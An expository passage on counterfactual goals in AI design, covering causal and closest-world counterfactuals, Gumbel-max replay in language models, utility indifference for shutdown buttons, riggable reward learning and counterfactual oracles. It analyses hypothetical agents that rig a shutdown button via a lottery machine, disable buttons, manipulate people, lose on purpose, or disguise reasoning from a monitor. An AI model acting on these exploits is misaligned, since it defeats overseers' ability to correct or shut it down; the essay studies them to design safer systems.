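However, an intervention sets a variable to a value, and some events don't have that form. Suppose the goal refers to the two rain gauges agreeing exactly, on a day when the first reads 0.8 and the second reads 0.2. As before, the reviewer scores releasing the water at 100 times the first reading and holding it at 60. Releasing beats holding with a score of 80 if we make the second gauge copy the first, but loses with a score of 20 if we make the first copy the second. The designers still have to choose which gauge to change, though anyone reading the definition can see which one they chose.

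A more serious limitation is that do(E) removes only the influences *on* E. Everything that E causes still happens, including the reviewer's reaction. An intruder is very unlikely in the system's model, but the modeled reviewer doesn't know that, and may still suspect a break-in and reject every plan. Christiano's objection about panicking people therefore applies just as much to interventions, and designers would still need something like Armstrong's two gates to make the loss look ordinary.

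Pearl's first step can also bring back the problem of measure-zero events, because it conditions on the actual observations. In the example with X, Y and Z, the observed values had probability zero, but this caused no problem because only one setting of the background variables fits them. Now suppose the system has observed that the gauges agree exactly, and asks what verdict the reviewer would give if the report were lost. The first step then has to condition on either the difference or the ratio. Forcing the loss afterward doesn't change the inference about the readings, so the better plan still depends on which one is used. But when the observation is real, the instruments that produced it can determine which to use.

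### The closest world

The philosophers Robert Stalnaker and David Lewis had earlier given an account of "what would have happened" that needs no equations. It starts from *possible worlds*, complete ways that things could have been, and a ranking of how similar they are to ours. For Stalnaker, "if E had happened, C would have happened" is true when C is true in the closest world where E happens. Lewis allowed for ties, and for worlds that get closer and closer without end. On his version, the sentence is true when some world with both E and C is closer than any world with E but without C. (If E is impossible, both count it as true.)

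Lewis also turned the idea into a rule for probabilities, called *imaging*. Each world's probability moves to the closest world in which E is true. In the notation of Gallow, in *Counterfactual Decision Theory Is Causal Decision Theory*, slightly adapted, the new probability of C is

P_E(C) = Σ P(w) · w_E(C)

where the sum runs over all worlds w, and w_E(C) is 1 if C holds in the closest E-world to w and 0 if it doesn't. Later versions let a world's probability spread over several E-worlds, so that w_E(C) can also lie between 0 and 1.

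Three worlds are enough to show how imaging differs from conditioning. (The probabilities are simpler than in the full dropped-report example.)

| World | Prior | After conditioning on a loss | After imaging on a loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calm, report arrives | 0.97 | 0 | 0 |
| Calm, report lost | 0.01 | 0.33 | 0.98 |
| Storm, report lost | 0.02 | 0.67 | 0.02 |

Conditioning removes the first world and scales up the probabilities of the other two in proportion. Imaging moves the first world's probability of 0.97 to the calm world with a lost report, because the two worlds differ only in whether the report is lost. The probability of a storm rises to 2/3 under conditioning but stays at 0.02 under imaging. With the reviewer's usual scores, holding the water gets 43 under conditioning and 89 under imaging, while releasing it gets 73 and 60.

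The result depends on which world counts as closest. Someone could argue that losing a report on a calm day requires a freak fault, whereas storms ordinarily cause losses, so the stormy world is the smaller departure from normal. In that case, the 0.97 moves to the stormy world, the probability of a storm becomes 0.99, and releasing beats holding by 80 to 21.

Lewis's standard ranking avoids this by keeping the past as it was and allowing a "small miracle" just before E. Pearl regarded interventions as a more disciplined replacement for these miracles, in which the equations state exactly what changes. But Lewis's framework doesn't require the standard ranking. *Causality Without Causal Models* (2025) gives an example based on a standard story in which Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's hits first. If Suzy doesn't throw either in the closest world where Billy doesn't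 throw, the bottle survives there, and Billy's throw counts as a cause of the breakage even though his rock never hit the bottle.

### A juror told to disregard a fact

Armstrong's *Which counterfactuals should an AI follow?* compares four readings of a supposition. In its example, RM is on trial for killing Tybalt C. A journalist giving evidence blurts out that RM took part in a street brawl with the Capulet gang. The judge tells the jury to disregard this and act as if RM had not been involved. In a juror's model of the case, taking part makes RM 99.9% likely to be of bad character, and bad character makes him 99.9% likely to be guilty. The remarks in court match the truth about the brawl 99.9% of the time.

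On the *causal* reading, the juror cuts the brawl off from its causes and sets it to false. But the juror still remembers the remarks, which now need another explanation. Armstrong suggests a conspiracy that put pressure on the journalist and the judge. Conspirators would not need to frame a guilty man, so the juror would conclude that RM is innocent, which the judge did not intend. Armstrong doesn't say how likely a conspiracy is, but without a brawl or a conspiracy, the probability of the remarks is only 1 in 1,000. If a conspiracy had a prior probability of 1 in 1,000 and was certain to produce the remarks, it would therefore end up about 50% likely.

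This difficulty arises because the juror sets the brawl to false first and considers the remarks afterward. Pearl's three steps go in the opposite order. The juror would first infer from the remarks that the brawl probably happened, then set it to false and recompute. In the recomputed world, the journalist most likely says nothing about a brawl. If the brawl had a prior of 1 in 10, the conspiracy would be only about 1% likely. Armstrong's example is therefore a weaker objection to Pearl's counterfactuals than to a design that alters a model and then feeds it real observations, which would be an easy mistake to make with a system that continually updates its beliefs.

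Armstrong also objects that the answer depends on which way a causal arrow is drawn. Suppose RM has a tattoo that marks him as a member of the Montague gang, and every member took part in the brawl. If membership led to the brawl, setting "RM took part in the brawl" to false leaves him a member, and the juror has to believe that every member fought except him. If the brawl was an initiation, the arrow runs from the brawl to membership, and the same change means RM is no longer a member. Armstrong argues that most laws of physics work equally well in both directions of time, so many arrows could be drawn either way.

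Someone who knows whether RM joined before or after the brawl can tell which of the two drawings is correct. But observational data often fit both drawings equally well, so a system that learned its causal model from such data could have the arrow backward and still make excellent predictions.

On the *evidential* reading, the juror supposes that the brawl didn't happen without cutting any arrows. The conspiracy remains, and RM's tattoo now needs explaining too, perhaps by a mad tattooist who works on people in their sleep. If things are that strange, RM may well be innocent.

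Under the *closest-world* reading, the juror can change the observations as well. In the nearest world without the brawl, nobody mentions it and RM has no tattoo, so nothing odd needs explaining. The juror knows that this world isn't the actual one, but it is ordinary and easy to reason about. However, the juror needs a measure of distance between worlds, which Armstrong leaves for later.

Even this fails if the juror knows too much. Suppose the juror is an old friend of RM's who watched him plan the brawl, saw it happen and discussed it with him afterward. Removing the brawl would mean removing a large part of the juror's own life. Similarly, most of us can easily imagine that the dinosaurs died out 55 million years ago, but a paleontologist knows of many fossils that point to 66 million. Under Armstrong's *closest-model* reading, we replace the expert's model with the nearest one that a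 non-expert might have, and make the supposition in that model.

The right non-expert model depends on why somebody is asking. If a television commentator gave the date of 55 million years, we might only need to imagine that the commentator is well informed, without supposing anything about the fossils. The closest-model reading is therefore the most faithful to what the judge wants, but also the hardest to program, because the designers have to specify the purpose of the supposition as well as its content. One commenter on the post suggests a simpler approach for software, which is to have the decision made by a separate process that never receives the forbidden observation. That would work for "disregard the remark", but it would leave open whether the brawl happened, and the judge asked the jury to suppose that it didn't.

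### Keeping the laws and changing the past

An intervention breaks one of the model's equations, while a *backtracking* counterfactual keeps them all and changes the background conditions. In the example where we observed X = 1, Y = 2 and Z = 2, the equation Y = X + V still holds, so if Y had been 3, then X or V must have been different. If only V had changed, Z would have been 3, as under intervention. If only X had changed, Z would have been 4. If X and V had each increased by 0.5, Z would have been 3.5, and there are infinitely many other possibilities.

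Von Kügelgen and colleagues choose among them by adding a distribution that gives the probability of each alternative background, given the actual one. They condition on both the actual observations and the supposed event, then predict from the resulting alternative background. If the added distribution equals the prior whatever the actual background is, the method reduces to ordinary conditioning on E. If it gives more probability to smaller changes from the actual background, the method becomes a closest-world rule.

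We might expect a strong preference for small changes to keep the storm out of the dropped-report example, but it doesn't. Take a calm day on which the report arrived, and use a rule that von Kügelgen and colleagues credit to the psychologists Lucas and Kemp. Each background condition keeps its actual value with probability s, and otherwise we draw it again from its prior. Assume that separate background conditions determine how the relay would behave in calm weather and in a storm. The report can then be lost in two main ways:

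- The weather is redrawn and comes up stormy, and the relay fails in the storm, with probability (1 − s) × 0.01 × 0.01.
- The relay's behavior in calm weather is redrawn and comes up faulty, with probability very close to (1 − s) × 0.0001.

The two probabilities are almost equal and the factor 1 − s cancels, so the chance of a storm is about a half no matter how close s is to 1. With the one-in-a-million chip, the same arithmetic again gives a 91% probability that there was an intruder. When only an unlikely change in the background can explain the loss, the more likely causes get more of the probability, even if we insist on changing as little as possible.

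Backtracking can also fail to give an answer. If a model contains no way for the relay to lose a report, no background conditions will produce a loss, though an intervention could still force one. But Armstrong's complaint about arrows doesn't apply to backtracking. Von Kügelgen and colleagues show that models can have identical backtracking counterfactuals whether X causes Y, Y causes X, or a third factor causes both.

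Designers can't rely on ordinary English to show which kind of supposition they mean. Psychologists cited by von Kügelgen and colleagues found that people are more likely to backtrack when asked about the causes of a supposed event, but mostly don't when asked about its effects. A reviewer's verdict is an effect, so a goal defined by one is more naturally read as an intervention, but that is only a matter of usage.

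### What experiments can't settle

Designers who choose Pearl's account may still be unable to find out what it implies. Two models can predict the same result for every experiment on their variables and still imply opposite answers about what would have happened if something had been different.

Let X be 0 if the report arrives and 1 if it is lost, and let Y be 1 if the reviewer approves the plan and 0 if not. Let N be the reviewer's mood, a fair coin toss that is independent of X and that nobody can see. In the first model,

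Y = N

so the report makes no difference. In the second,

Y = X xor N

which means that Y is 1 when exactly one of X and N is 1. A mood that leads to approval when the report arrives leads to rejection when it is lost, and vice versa.

These two models agree on every intervention on X and Y:

- If we set X to either value, Y is 1 with probability 1/2 in both models.
- If we set Y, the distribution of X doesn't change, because Y is not a cause of X.
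- If we set both, nothing is left to predict.
- If we only watch, X and Y are independent in both models, and Y is 1 half of the time.

Suppose the report arrives and the reviewer rejects the plan, so X = 0 and Y = 0. Both models then imply that N = 0. If we set X to 1 and recompute Y, the first model gives Y = 0, which means the reviewer would certainly have rejected the plan if the report had been lost. The second gives Y = 1, which means the reviewer would certainly have approved it. We can't determine which model is right from any amount of data on X and Y.

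*Causal Inference Through the Structural Causal Marginal Problem* (Gresele, von Kügelgen and colleagues, 2022) describes the whole family to which these models belong. In our case, the probability that the verdict would have been different can be anything from 0 to 1 without affecting the result of any experiment. The paper also shows that evidence about *other* causes of Y can sometimes rule out part of the family, so measuring more variables may help when repeating the same measurements doesn't.

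The ambiguity grows with the size of the system. With 20 independent pairs like X and Y, each following one model or the other, there are 2²⁰ (about a million) possible sets of counterfactual answers, all consistent with every experiment. *The Causal Description Gap* (Emadi, 2026) proves that the missing information can grow in proportion to the number of variables, and in some systems in proportion to its square. The experiments in these proofs set ordinary variables and leave the background alone. Somebody who could hold N fixed while changing X would see which model was right. This can be done with a computer program's random numbers but not with a human reviewer's mood.

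The problem affects only some conditional goals. A system that plans at dawn needs only the average verdict under do(X = 1), and both models put the chance of approval at 1/2. The problem arises when the goal depends on what this reviewer, who has just rejected this plan, would have decided if the report had been lost.

### Replaying a language model's random numbers

If a language model plays the reviewer, the hidden coin is part of the software. The model computes a probability for each possible next token (a word or part of a word), and a separate routine, the sampler, draws one at random. The probabilities don't determine which token the sampler would have drawn if the prompt had been different.

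Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues (2024), in *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models*, fill this gap with a *Gumbel-max* sampler. For each possible next token, the sampler draws a random number from the Gumbel distribution, a bell-like curve, and adds it to the logarithm of the token's probability. It then picks the token with the highest total. This reproduces the original probabilities exactly, and we can save the random numbers. To find out what the model would have written, we change the text and run the model again with the same numbers.

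In one trial, Llama 3 8B-Instruct wrote a story about a Captain Lyra who finds a legendary island and loses everything she loves. Chatzi and colleagues then changed her name to Maeve and had the model continue from there. With new random numbers, the story diverged after a few words. When the model reused the random numbers saved from the first version, the story stayed the same for two sentences, but then the captain wished for her lost love and got him back. They also changed single tokens in two language models' answers to 2,000 questions, and the continuations were closer to the original text when the models reused the saved numbers.

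The similarity is partly built into Gumbel-max samplers, which have a property called *counterfactual stability*. *Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models* (2019) introduced this property. An outcome can replace the observed one only if the change multiplies its probability by a larger factor than the observed outcome's. For example, suppose the sampler picks A when A has probability 0.6 and B has 0.4. If the probabilities had been 0.7 and 0.3, it would still have picked A.

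Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues (2024), in *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models*, start from text generated with random numbers that nobody saved. They infer numbers that could have produced the text, which is Pearl's first step, and then run an altered model with those numbers. In one test, they edited GPT2-XL to place the Louvre in Rome and regenerated 75 sentences that had placed it in Paris. Of the new versions, 54.6% put the museum in Rome and 45.4% still put it in Paris, and unrelated details often changed too.

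The two-model problem also arises with the sampler. Suppose a simulated reviewer approves a plan with probability 1/2 whether the prompt says the report arrived or was lost. A Gumbel-max sampler with the same saved random numbers will give the same verdict both times, as in the model Y = N. Another sampler might draw a number between 0 and 1, and approve below 1/2 when the report arrived but above 1/2 when it was lost. With the same number, it gives opposite verdicts, as in Y = X xor N. Nobody could distinguish the samplers by their outputs without fixing the random numbers.

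Beckers (2025), in *Large Language Models as Nondeterministic Causal Models*, argues that a language model is meant to be a set of probabilities and the sampler only implements them, so we shouldn't look for a hidden coin. To find out what the model might have written for another prompt, we can just run it on that prompt. On this view, the simulated reviewer would have approved the plan with probability 1/2, whatever it did the first time.

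Beckers also shows that Gumbel-max sampling adds assumptions beyond stability. In an example with three outcomes, the observed one becomes impossible under the new prompt, and the other two have probabilities of 0.4 and 0.6. The Gumbel-max model changes these to 0.35 and 0.65, though nothing in the observation justifies the change. If 1,000 outcomes are equally likely under both prompts, stability forces the second answer to match the first, while Beckers's account leaves all 1,000 equally likely.

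Reusing random numbers is still convenient. *Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation* (2025) shares them between two models to compare them, and *Gumbel Machine* (2026) replays them to produce alternative versions of students' writing. But *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents* (2025) objects that the method always makes the observed token more likely. That helps a user who wants an edited text to stay close to the original, but in a goal it would bias the simulated reviewer toward repeating its earlier verdict. A system that once got the reviewer to accept a flattering report could then keep some of the benefit in the hypothetical where no report arrived.

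### Whether there is a fact to find

Beckers and the users of Gumbel-max samplers are repeating an older dispute in philosophy about whether there is a fact about how a coin would have landed if somebody had tossed it. Stalnaker accepted a principle called conditional excluded middle, by which either "it would have landed heads" or "it would not have landed heads" is true. Lewis rejected it, holding that the closest worlds in which somebody tosses the coin include some with heads and some with tails, so both sentences are false. Stalnaker later suggested that the either-or statement can be true even though neither half is definitely true.

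Gallow shows how a decision rule can go wrong if it assumes such facts exist when they don't. Suppose a bet costs $100 and pays $1 if a coin lands heads. The rule multiplies the value of each outcome by the probability that it *would* result. If "you would lose $99" and "you would lose $100" are both certainly false, both products are zero, and so is the value of the bet. The rule therefore permits a bet that is certain to lose money.

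A conditional goal could fail in the same way. Suppose that if the report were lost, a reviewer would have an even chance of scoring a plan at 90 or 20. A goal that multiplies each score by the probability that the reviewer *would* give it would value this plan at zero, below a poor plan that was sure to get 10, because there is no fact about which score the reviewer would give. Lewis fixes this by assuming facts about chances instead of outcomes. It is a fact that each score would have a chance of 1/2, so the plan is worth 55. The philosophers Jordan Howard Sobel and James Joyce assume even less and use a version of imaging that spreads each world's probability over several others.

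The dispute also covers days when the relay does lose the report. If the reviewer then gives the plan 90, both Stalnaker and Lewis count it as true that the reviewer would have given 90 if the report had been lost, simply because both things happened. Hájek, in *Consequentialism, Cluelessness, Clumsiness, and Counterfactuals*, questions that inference. If the verdict was a matter of chance, the fact that the reviewer gave 90 may not establish that the reviewer would have given 90. A goal defined by the average verdict avoids this question, because the scores from many lost reports average 55 whether or not each score shows what would have happened.

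## When the system can influence the event its goal supposes

So far, the system could not change the probability of the event its goal supposes, because the relay lost reports at the same rate whatever the plan was. If the system could jam its own relay, it could choose which days count toward its goal. Suppose a reckless plan has a 1 in 100 chance of working brilliantly, which the reviewer would score 100, and otherwise floods the valley, which the reviewer would score 0. The system waits to see how the plan turns out and jams the relay only after a success. Almost every lost report then follows a success, so the expected verdict given a loss is about 98, even though the plan floods the valley 99 times in 100.

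Researchers ran into this problem when they tried to design an agent that wouldn't care about its own off switch.

### A button the agent should not care about

Suppose people want an agent to pursue one goal until somebody presses a button, then switch to another. Let u be its score on the first goal and v its score on the second, which might be to shut down safely. An agent that cared only about u would try to keep people away from the button. An agent that would be scored on v after the switch might press the button itself if it expected to score more that way. Armstrong proposed *utility indifference*, which is meant to remove both motives by compensating the agent for the switch.

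Write s = 0 if nobody presses the button and s = 1 if somebody does. In one version of the method, the utility of an action a is

- u, if s = 0
- v − E[v | s = 1; a] + E[u | s = 0; a], if s = 1

When somebody presses the button, the formula subtracts what the agent expected to get from v after a press and adds what it expected to get from u without one.

To find out what this agent maximizes, we can average the two cases separately. Without a press, the expected utility is E[u | s = 0; a]. With a press, the expected value of v cancels the term being subtracted, which again leaves E[u | s = 0; a]. The overall expected utility is therefore

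P(s = 0; a) × E[u | s = 0; a] + P(s = 1; a) × E[u | s = 0; a] = E[u | s = 0; a]

because the two probabilities add up to 1. The agent has a conditional goal, and its conditioning event is that nobody presses the button. Making a press more or less likely doesn't help it in itself, as intended. But it can gain a great deal by controlling *when* the press happens.

Suppose u is normally 10, but 1,000 if the agent wins a lottery with odds of one in a million. The agent buys a ticket and builds a machine that presses the button unless the ticket wins. The button then stays up only if the agent wins, so E[u | s = 0; a] is 1,000. Buying the ticket without building the machine gives an expected u of only 10.00099. The agent would choose the machine even over a plan certain to raise u to 900. The ticket almost always loses and the machine presses the button, but the compensation then credits the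 agent as if it had won.

The fault lies in dividing by a probability that the agent controls. With the machine, the cases without a press contribute 0.001 to the expected value of u, but their probability is 0.000001, so dividing gives 1,000. Dividing by P(E) is harmless only if no action changes P(E).

Leaving out the division causes the opposite problem. If the agent received u when nobody pressed the button and 0 otherwise, the machine would be worth 0.001. But suppose people would press the button half the time. Leaving the button alone would then be worth 5 and disabling it 10, so the agent would disable it.

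### Tying the goal to a random event

Armstrong's own version of the method uses a random event that the agent can't affect. Suppose the button's signal travels along a wire that very occasionally fails. The agent switches goals only if somebody presses the button and the signal gets through. Its compensation is now the expected value of u given that somebody pressed the button and the wire failed. The value of an action becomes

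P(s = 0; a) × E[u | s = 0; a] + P(s = 1; a) × E[u | s = 1 and the wire fails; a]

With the lottery machine, the first term covers the one-in-a-million win, worth 1,000, and the second covers every other outcome, worth 10. The total is 10.00099, the same as for buying a ticket without the machine. The trick works again if the agent can tamper with the wire, because it can then guarantee a press and cut the wire only after a win.

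*The best value indifference method (so far)* calls goals built on random events like this *causal counterfactuals*, since the random event stands in for an intervention. In a more symmetrical version, a hidden mechanism has a tiny chance of holding the button up and an equal chance of pushing it down, whatever anybody does. The agent earns u, the normal goal, only in the first case and v, the shutdown goal, only in the second. Neither case depends on who pushes the button, so the agent has no reason to push or protect it. Because the agent can't see the mechanism, it pursues u if the button stays up and v if the button goes down.

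However, this agent will accept terrible bets. In the cases that matter to it, the button's position doesn't depend on what people want. Suppose it sees somebody reaching for the button, and a bystander offers to pay it $110 if the button stays up in exchange for $100 if it goes down. If money is equally useful for both goals, the agent treats the press as a fair coin toss, expects to gain $5 and takes the bet, even though it will almost certainly lose $100.

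Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards*, prove a theorem that explains this behavior. Let Z be an event that the agent can't influence. If the agent gets a fixed reward c when Z happens and a reward R otherwise, its expected reward is

c × P(Z) + (1 − P(Z)) × E[R | not Z]

The agent's choices affect only the last factor, so it behaves exactly like an agent that maximizes R and believes Z is impossible. If Z is a coin landing heads, for example, the agent will bet against heads at any odds.

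The other problem is that people may resist. If they press the button and nothing happens, they may try to stop the agent by other means, such as explosives, and this would lower u. We have seen that people's reactions to a rare event can spoil a goal that supposes it. Here those reactions also give the agent a motive to act in advance, for example by manipulating people so that they won't resist. The designers could tell everybody to do nothing if the button fails, but relying on that would be unwise.

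The method looks better when the random event is fairly ordinary. In Armstrong and O'Rourke's example, a robot at a concert gives wristbands to people who seem old enough to drink, and later serves drinks. Half of the audience is old enough, and the robot can tell from a person's looks two-thirds of the time. A human checks 1% of people, and the robot loses a point for each mistake this finds. It gains a point for each drink it serves to somebody with a wristband. The robot does best by giving everybody a wristband, which earns 0.99 points per person, compared with about 0.50 for following its judgment of age.

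The repaired version counts drinks only for people the human checked, and scores each drink by the person's actual age. The robot can't influence who gets checked, so its best policy is to give wristbands and drinks only to people it believes are old enough. A 1% spot check is also unlikely to alarm anyone.

### Correcting the agent's beliefs instead

In Armstrong's later method, from *The best value indifference method (so far)*, the agent gives each possible goal a probability of being right and updates these probabilities as it observes more. An action is *biased* if it changes the average of the probabilities the agent expects to end up with. Honest learning can't change this average, because if we now think a goal is 50% likely to be right, we can't also expect tomorrow's evidence to make us, on average, 60% sure. The method calculates the bias of each action and removes it from the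 agent's later beliefs, without using a rare event.

For example, suppose the agent starts with a 50% probability for u, and some action would leave it with either 50% or 70%, with equal chances. The average would be 60%, so the method lowers both results by 10 percentage points. If subtraction would produce a number below 0 or above 1, the method uses the closest valid probabilities that average to the starting probability. If the agent tampers with people so that they choose u 90% of the time instead of 50%, it gives u a weight of about 56% when they choose u and zero when they choose v, which keeps the average at 50%.

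We can apply this to a lottery machine that makes people choose u only if the ticket wins. When the ticket loses, the agent still gives u a weight of about one half, since otherwise the average weight would fall. The correction reduces the machine's value over just buying a ticket from about 990 points to about 0.0005, if the machine has no effect on v. The agent's bets also stay sensible, because the correction applies only to its beliefs about goals.

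The drawback is that an agent that has tampered with people no longer does what they ask. In the example, they chose u and got a mixture of u and v. Armstrong replies that this discourages tampering, since the agent will tend to score higher when people's wishes match its own weights. If it later manipulates people into agreeing with it, that will on average only undo its earlier manipulation, though it will still have manipulated them twice.

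A commenter tried and failed to express a simple shutdown problem in this framework. The method requires a probability for each goal before anyone has touched the button, and the problem doesn't specify one. Armstrong suggested using the probability of each command if the agent followed a fixed default policy, which the designers would have to choose. The same commenter questioned the post's account of which methods let an agent influence its goal without biasing it. Armstrong agreed and corrected the post. The agent can neither bias nor influence a causal counterfactual, but it can do both when its goal conditions on the button itself.

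### Learning a goal without steering it

Armstrong and colleagues define both faults precisely. A learning process assigns a probability to each reward function R, given the full history h of the agent's actions and observations.

- The process is *riggable*, or biased, if the agent's choice of policy can change the expected reward function.
- It is *uninfluenceable* if the history matters only as evidence about the environment. That is, some fixed rule says how likely each reward function is to be right in each environment μ, and P(R | h) = Σ P(R | μ) × P(μ | h).

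An uninfluenceable process is never riggable, but a process can be influenceable without being riggable. Suppose a child asks a parent for career advice, and the first answer determines the right career. Each parent is equally likely to say "banker" or "doctor", independently of the other. Both careers are then equally likely whichever parent the child asks, so the process isn't riggable. But it is influenceable, because if the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor", the right career depends on whom the child asks, and no fact about the world determines it.

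In a chess example, a coin toss decides whether an agent plays white or black, and the agent is rewarded if its own side wins. Before the toss, it can swap the rewards so that it is rewarded if the other side wins. Each reward function still has a probability of one half, so the process isn't riggable. But losing on purpose is far easier than winning, so the agent swaps them. It can't change how likely each goal is, but it can choose the circumstances in which it has each one. The 0.0005 points that remained in the lottery example arise in the same way.

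Riggable processes allow worse behavior. Suppose the child knows that the mother will say "banker", worth 10, and the father "doctor", worth 1, and that asking the mother carries a one-point penalty. The child asks her anyway, for a total of 9. Yet the penalty makes asking her the worse choice for both a future banker and a future doctor. Armstrong and colleagues prove that any riggable process can lead to this kind of certain loss if we relabel its reward functions suitably.

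Their remedy generalizes the envelope example. The designers choose a default policy. For each possible environment, they define the right reward function as the one the agent *would have learned* by following that policy. The agent's actual actions then give it only evidence about the environment. In the version of their simulation with four equally likely pairs of answers, the default was to ask the mother. The ordinary learner asked the father, who was nearer, and got a nominal score of 5.2 but a true score of 2.45. The counterfactual learner walked to the mother and scored 5.0.

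The remedy has a serious drawback. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that if people can modify the learning process while it runs, it will almost certainly be riggable. The designers therefore have to settle a great deal in advance, including what counts as "asking" and who counts as a "parent". This conflicts with the purpose of a shutdown button, which is to let people change their minds later.

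Hudson (2025), in *Corrigibility Transformation*, keeps the button. The agent can refuse any update to its goal without penalty. For each action, it receives a reward equal to the value the action would have had if the agent had refused updates, plus a small bonus δ if it accepts them. It maximizes only this immediate reward, which it receives before carrying out the action.

In Hudson's example, an agent crosses a grid to reach a target, and one tile on the way may trigger a shutdown request. A detour leads to a button that disables such requests. Suppose going straight and refusing requests is worth 10, the detour is worth 9, and going straight and accepting requests is worth 5. Under the new goal, going straight and accepting is worth 10 + δ, more than any alternative. The agent also gains nothing from the lottery machine here. It can refuse a shutdown whether or not its ticket wins, so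 the ticket is worth 10.00099 with or without the machine.

In Hudson's grid experiments, standard training led agents to avoid updates, but the transformed goal did not. With language models, Hudson changed only the prompt, but this sharply reduced how often they disguised their reasoning to avoid a monitor that could shut them down. The approach's weak point is its assumption that the agent loses nothing by refusing. If people would respond to a refused shutdown with explosives, the agent would again seem to have a reason to stop them beforehand.

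### Oracles whose answers nobody reads

The counterfactual oracle avoids much of this trouble because its only action is to give an answer. It gets a reward only when a random device erases that answer before anyone reads it, and its reward is fixed at zero otherwise. The theorem about fixed rewards implies that it will act as if people never read its answers.

We can also describe the design as supervised learning, without mentioning rewards. The operators hide the system's answers to a random sample of questions, wait for the outcomes and train the system on those outcomes. People read the remaining answers, but the system doesn't learn from those questions. Unlike in ordinary training, the operators choose the sample after the system has answered, so it can't distinguish a training question from a real one. The training data also stay up to date as the world changes.

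On this reading, when people read the answer, it is better to skip the training step than to record a reward of zero, because the zero might act as feedback. But learning can be slow. If the device erases 1 answer in 10,000, the system needs about 10 million questions to get 1,000 training steps.

Other oracles may also exist, which is a more fundamental difficulty. *Underspecification of Oracle AI* describes two companies that each ask their own counterfactual oracle about the same prices. Each oracle predicts what would happen if nobody read its own answer but people did read the other's. We can work out the result using the profit simulation by Armstrong and O'Rourke, in which a company heading for a profit of 6 ends up with 4.2 plus 60% of the published forecast. If the second oracle forecasts 6, the first should forecast 7.8. The second should then forecast 8.88, and so on as both forecasts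 converge on 10.5. If investors react to two identical forecasts as they would to one, the profit will be 10.5. The forecasts are then a self-fulfilling prophecy, which the design was meant to prevent.

The companies could solve this by sharing a random device that erases both answers at once. Both oracles would then answer 6. But the owners of all the relevant oracles would have to cooperate. A single owner can also cause the problem by asking again, so Armstrong and O'Rourke forbid operators to put the same question to a second oracle after an erasure. People who badly want an answer may well rephrase the question, though, and the training data will then include the effects of the second answer.

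The operators also have to make sure that the right answer still becomes available after an erasure. If they ask whether a medical treatment will work, somebody has to test it even though nobody has read the forecast. People must not look at an erased answer, so an automatic scorer is the only check on a powerful system's reward. The operators can make the scorer harder to fool by keeping it extremely simple, such as a program that subtracts the forecast from a recorded number, but they still have to secure the record.

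We could instead suppose a world in which the oracle doesn't exist. But people in that world would have good reason to build one, and a world where nobody can build one may be too unlike ours to be useful. *Underspecification of Oracle AI* suggests supposing that a much simpler oracle with fixed answers has replaced the original. However, no one can train a system on outcomes from such a world, because it never occurs.

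Training may also fail to produce the intended kind of oracle. Historical data contain no cases in which the system's own forecast affected the outcome, so they can't distinguish a system that predicts what will happen if nobody reads its answer from one that takes its readers into account. Random erasures can, because the second system will make mistakes when nobody reads its answer. But erasures can't show whether a system that passes this test is indifferent to what happens when people do read its answer. Similarly, a person who knows that Superman is fictional can still choose an answer about him to impress friends. The design also assumes that the oracle cares only about the current question. If it wanted later copies of itself to do well, it could use the answers people read to help them.

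### Predictors that ignore their own effects

A forecast can change what people do even when it has no basis. In one study in *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider* (2026), 201 people repeatedly chose between taking one box and taking two while an AI predicted their choice. The participants didn't know that the AI made the same prediction every time. When it always predicted two boxes, people moved toward that choice, and its accuracy rose. When it always predicted one box, its accuracy stayed about the same. So a fixed prediction can fulfill itself, but in this experiment only the two-box prediction did.

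A predictor trained on outcomes could learn to exploit this. Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, describes a founder who asks how likely her startup is to succeed. Her investors will read the answer, and announcing 0.1, 0.8 or 0.9 would make that number the actual probability of success. Under a squared-error score, a self-fulfilling forecast p has an expected penalty of p(1 − p), which is 0.09 for 0.1 and 0.9, and 0.16 for 0.8. A predictor minimizing this penalty would reject 0.8 only because that forecast makes the outcome less predictable, and it would need a tie-break to choose between probable failure and probable success.

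Better scoring rules help only in part. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) shows that when forecasts influence outcomes, the best-scoring forecast generally isn't the forecaster's honest belief. With two possible outcomes and limited influence, a suitable rule can bring the best-scoring forecast as close as we like to one that stays accurate after it is announced, but no rule can guarantee this with more than two outcomes.

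Another approach is to never score the predictor on the consequences of its answers. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), which describes a non-agentic "Scientist AI", acknowledges that even a pure predictor might in effect choose among self-fulfilling prophecies. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues develop the design further in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026). They train the predictor on a fixed set of data, and nothing that happens after the predictor's release can affect that training run. They call this *consequence-invariant* training. Later outcomes may enter the data for a future predictor, but only as ordinary observations.

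Such a predictor doesn't have to assume that nobody will read its answer. It can forecast the answer's effects by treating the answer as an intervention, do(answer = p), but it gains nothing by bringing those effects about. Separate code controls what is released. In an example from *AI Safety* (2026), an agent proposes to install a software patch, the predictor estimates the consequences, and fixed safety thresholds determine whether the agent may go ahead.

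A predictor could still turn out to be dangerous by accident. Bengio and colleagues prove that the probability of this is at most

C × R

where R is the largest share of dangerous predictors, before training, among those that fit the data equally well, and C is the largest factor by which training can increase that share. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the probability would be at most one in a million. These numbers are only an illustration, because nobody has measured either quantity. Bengio and colleagues argue that R is small because serious harm would take many coordinated errors, and that C is small because training never rewards such errors. The guarantee covers a single predictor, so it doesn't address cases like the two companies' oracles.

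This design still needs a way to choose among several self-fulfilling answers. Bengio and colleagues leave the choice to the separate code, which must follow written rules that people can inspect. Heitzig would rather have the oracle report a set of answers. Heitzig rejects the alternative of supposing that nobody reads the answer, because anyone who reads it knows the supposition is false.

Heitzig's rule picks the smallest set that stays accurate however readers narrow it down. If the set has to be an interval, and people react to it in a reasonably regular way, it runs from what would happen without an answer to the self-fulfilling value that repeated questions would lead to. In the profit example, that interval is 6 to 10.5. For the founder, whose chance of success without a forecast is 0.4, it would be 0.1 to 0.4. That interval leaves out the self-fulfilling answer of 0.9. A variant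 of the rule that includes every self-fulfilling answer gives 0.1 to 0.9. The oracle has no choice under either rule, but the designers have to choose between the rules, and the wider interval gives the founder very little information.

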